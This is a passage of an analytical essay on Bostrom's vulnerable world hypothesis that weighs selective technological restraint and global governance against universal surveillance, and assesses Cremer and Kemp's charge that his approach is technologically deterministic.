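Bostrom accepts a good deal of selective restraint. He advises scientists to stay away from laser isotope separation and bioweapons, and suggests that governments could require licences for amateur genetic engineering. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that ordinary laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. He also favours strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He says it might be prudent in practice to begin with limited measures like these.

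Bostrom doesn't think these precautions are enough, because they cover only some dangers and might be temporary. Other precautions have similar limits. Secrecy fails if somebody else makes the same discovery, and controlling materials fails if they are already widely available. Deterrence doesn't work on people who don't care about being caught. One laboratory's safety measures may achieve little if another laboratory later does the same work without them.

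The policy argument therefore needs the premise that selective restraint will eventually fail without stronger governance. The hypothesis already implies this, but the failure could be 5,000 years away, which would give people little reason to build a surveillance system now. The case for acting soon also requires a fair chance that restraint will fail soon.

Suppose that safety depends on 20 separate taboos, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. The chance that at least one would collapse within 50 years is 63 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, the figure would be about 10 per cent. Restraint would eventually fail at either rate, but the argument for drastic measures is much stronger at the higher one.

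Bostrom gives no such estimate. He argues that waiting is dangerous, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and a vulnerability might appear with only hours or days of warning. This is a good reason not to count on a last-minute response, but it doesn't show how likely such an emergency is within the next century.

Global governance might also fail to last "for ever". An institution with a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have only an even chance of lasting about 140 years. If the possibility of eventual collapse rules out restraint as a general solution, it should rule out this institution too. Bostrom could answer that a world government might be very hard to remove, but he lists that among its dangers.

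Policing can recover from a failure more easily than restraint can, which is an important difference in Bostrom's favour. Once somebody publishes an easy recipe for mass destruction, people can't un-invent it, but a week's lapse in policing does harm only if somebody attacks during that week. A society can therefore survive some lapses in policing, though perhaps very few if one release of a pathogen could kill billions.

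### Using governance to enforce restraint

Restricting technology and strengthening governance are not really separate options, because effective global governance could also enforce restraint. Bostrom includes among its tasks to "regulate development races and deployment of potential black-ball technologies".

The elimination argument is limited by present conditions, because Bostrom judges restraint too weak largely on the grounds that today's world can't enforce it everywhere or make it last. A world body that could inspect laboratories and punish states for breaking treaties might do much better, and it might need to watch far fewer people. Before anybody has made a dangerous pathogen, inspectors have to monitor the laboratories that could make it, perhaps several thousand, whereas the police may have to monitor eight billion people once the recipe is public and easy to follow.

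Bostrom leaves room for giving up some dangerous research. When he discusses a pathogen that could kill billions, he says every state would need continuous surveillance of its citizens "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse. A strictly enforced ban might be such a mechanism when experts can recognize the danger early.

Enforced restraint wouldn't cover dangers that nobody suspects, and a ban can draw attention to the secret it is meant to protect, as it does in "easy nukes". The elimination argument therefore supports global governance more strongly than it supports universal surveillance, which would be needed mainly for dangers that people discover too late to contain.

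Ćirković goes further and asks why society should wait for dangerous inventions to appear before regulating them. He says all three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only once a dangerous technology has been invented, and that controlling innovation at its source would make more sense. This is a fair criticism of relying on police, but it overlooks the regulation of development that Bostrom assigns to global governance. Ćirković also says that Bostrom's paper mentions technology policy in only one place, but the first policy implication it lists is about technology policy.

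### Drifting into surveillance

Bostrom illustrates very effective policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could use the system. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and the savings from lower crime might more than cover this.

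Bostrom thinks society could drift close to the Panopticon without any great shock. Companies would collect data to target advertisements and set prices. The public would demand action against child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and authoritarian governments would want to suppress their opponents. Each step might be convenient for somebody, and eventually the Panopticon would be only "one more turn of the screw" away.

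This passage comes closer than any other in the paper to saying that technology shapes politics by itself. It resembles Langdon Winner's idea of technological drift. But Bostrom presents drift as one possibility and a crash programme by frightened governments as another. His explanation also depends on what people want, such as profit, convenience and power, so different laws or tastes could change the outcome. He is less sure about drift online, where encryption and anonymity tools work against surveillance.

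Surveillance that spreads by drift might also fail to provide the protection Bostrom has in mind. A camera network designed for advertising or catching dissidents may be useless for recognizing someone who is growing a pathogen at home. It would do nothing by itself to create global governance. And if comprehensive surveillance were inevitable, there would be little point in giving people a reason to support it, and they would do better to argue about who controls it.

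Bostrom describes a system of "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use the data. He also argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis.

The pre-emption argument is close to the excuse that somebody else will build it anyway, which Bostrom criticizes when scientists use it. Bostrom does claim that the early system would be safer than the later one, which the scientists' excuse doesn't require. But his argument works only if the later project is likely and the earlier one would prevent it. He also notes that even a system that worked as intended could inspire other systems that lack its democratic safeguards.

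Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would work. They say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. That is relevant but not decisive, since no American programme has come close to making everyone wear a camera. Their more serious objection is that the organizations that create many of the worst hazards, such as military–industrial complexes, technology companies and powerful states, often control the surveillance as well. A government might watch every amateur biologist and still fail to prevent an accident or a theft at its own weapons laboratory.

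### What Cremer and Kemp charge

Cremer and Kemp criticize the whole techno-utopian approach to existential risk as deterministic, and only part of this criticism concerns the vulnerable world hypothesis. They published the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021 and left the passages on determinism almost unchanged in the 2024 chapter.

The critics' general charge is that this approach treats hazards as arising "naturally and apolitically" from technological progress that is inevitable and nearly autonomous. That view of progress is the development component of determinism. They say key texts describe regulating or stopping technology as very difficult, undesirable or impossible, citing books by Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees and a 2013 paper by Bostrom. They also mention Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, but they don't cite the vulnerable world paper at this point.

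The accusation fits that paper in one respect. Bostrom writes that continued research will eventually reach the black ball, but he says little about who pays for dangerous research or why. Cremer and Kemp are right that the political and economic causes of invention deserve more attention than a metaphor about prospectors gives them. But "apolitically" does not describe his argument about effects, because he traces civilization's exposure to two "structural properties of the contemporary world order", its weak preventive policing and weak global governance.

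Cremer and Kemp also argue that the reasons for neglecting bans hardly matter. Some writers believe the completion conjecture, some think military and economic competition forces states to build useful weapons, and others merely think controlling technology is a poor use of effort. In each case, they say, people disregard the option of stopping a technology. They concede this might be "hard-nosed pragmatism" but say it looks identical to determinism in practice.

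The pragmatist's and the determinist's positions may look identical to an official who wants advice today. But if somebody found a cheap way to enforce a ban, a pragmatist would support the ban, while a determinist would still expect it to fail. So if we know which view somebody holds, we know what evidence could change their mind.

The usual alternative to bans is to slow some technologies and speed up others. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, or control the pace of so many connected fields. They reasonably ask why this approach would be easier than an outright ban or moratorium. Bostrom doesn't answer the question, but the problem of prediction also applies to selective bans, because a government has to know what to ban.

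### Is the determinism "prescriptive"?

The main text of *Democratising Risk* leaves open whether the determinism it criticizes is descriptive or prescriptive. A footnote in the 2021 version, repeated in the chapter, suggests that it is prescriptive.

The footnote is about Ord, who considers artificial intelligence the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp say that he nevertheless recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. They observe that researchers on existential risk are often much more willing to restrict dangerous biology. Biology may be easier to restrict, but they have seen no convincing argument that it is. They suggest that the researchers treat the two differently because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future these researchers want, while "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more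 dangerous, are not.

The comparison is a clever test, because a general belief that nobody can stop technology should apply equally to both fields. It suggests that the researchers aren't consistent determinists. But restraint might still be more feasible in one field than in the other. Matthijs Maas found that, historically, technologies seemed easier to restrain when they had no profitable intermediate uses. Most gain-of-function research has none, while AI clearly has them. Both explanations could be partly right, since people may find a ban less feasible when they don't want it.

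The footnote concerns Ord's advice on AI and can't be applied to Bostrom's hypothesis without further evidence. Bostrom does make a value judgement about stagnation in the vulnerable world paper, but he also asks scientists to avoid certain work in nuclear technology and geoengineering as well as biology.

### The passages about the hypothesis itself

Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's writing on the vulnerable world twice when they discuss stopping technology. They ask why people so rarely consider how to stop dangerous developments, and answer that writers usually consider this infeasible "or outright impossible", citing the 2019 paper for the last phrase. Later, quoting the magazine version by Bostrom and van der Merwe, they say that writers dismiss discontinuing "certain technological developments" as "hardly realistic" and extremely costly.

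The 2019 paper doesn't support either description. Bostrom calls ending inventive activity everywhere "hardly realistic", which is a weaker claim than "outright impossible". He says the failure of general relinquishment "does not imply" that limited restrictions are a bad idea. He also tells scientists which technologies to leave alone, though Cremer and Kemp's account gives no indication of this.

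Cremer and Kemp also call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", although he says he offers no judgement on the overall balance. The label affects how one reads his argument, but it isn't a charge of determinism. Anticipating the reply that he was only speculating, they point out that he published in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a magazine essay, a podcast and a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. This is good evidence that he wanted policymakers to take the idea seriously, but not that he thinks technology is beyond control.

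Their historical examples have a similar limitation. They say early steam engines replaced more reliable and efficient water mills because factory owners could put the engines in towns full of desperate workers. If so, employers' interests can determine which machine is adopted, even when a better one exists. But the factory owners weren't exercising restraint, and Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require the best machine to be adopted.

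### Critics with other complaints

Some critics of Bostrom's policy suggestions don't accuse him of determinism. Ćirković complains of nearly the opposite, that Bostrom treats invention as random, and calls the issue of determinism "completely orthogonal" to his own proposal to map possible technologies. Both descriptions fit the urn model, because each draw is random but a long series of draws can make a black ball almost certain.

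*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom trusts governments too much. It considers states unlikely to steer technology well even if they knew which inventions were dangerous. Its example is farm subsidies, which economists have long considered wasteful but almost every country has because they benefit a small, politically active group. The paper favors leaving decisions about technology to individuals, because other people's different decisions can offset one person's mistakes. That may work for ordinary products, but it is a poor answer to a Type 1 vulnerability, where one bad decision among millions may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

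These critics disagree about collective control of technology, the most important issue here. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom is too pessimistic about it, while the essay's author thinks he is too optimistic.

### Pessimism about restraint

Cremer and Kemp could make a better case without the misapplied quotations. They could grant that the hypothesis is a conditional claim that allows for political choice, and still object that Bostrom judges restraint much more harshly than surveillance. He faults restraint because it covers only some dangers and might not last. Yet he imagines a world in which every government, willingly or under compulsion, watches its citizens almost continuously, and a world capable of that could surely also close some laboratories.

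This objection is strong. Bostrom discusses selective restraint in a few paragraphs but describes the Panopticon in detail, including the automatic blurring of intimate body parts. He never compares the two under the same political assumptions. A fair comparison would require estimating what global governance could achieve by restricting research, and then how much danger would be left for universal surveillance to address.

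His best reply is that nobody can restrict what they don't foresee. Regulators have to identify a dangerous line of research before it succeeds, whereas police who watch for preparations to kill large numbers of people may not need to know in advance which technology the killers will use. The strength of this reply depends on how many black balls people could recognize in time. If global governance could prevent 80 per cent of them, universal surveillance would have only a fifth as many to deal with but would intrude on privacy about as much. If it could prevent only 10 per cent, the case for surveillance would hardly change.

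Neither Bostrom nor Cremer and Kemp estimate this share. Bostrom assumes that some warning is possible when he modifies his urn so that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour, but he doesn't say how reliable the clues are. Someone who thinks the clues are usually unreliable has a reason to prefer surveillance to restraint without believing that technology develops by itself, because governments that could stop any research they chose might still not know which research to stop.
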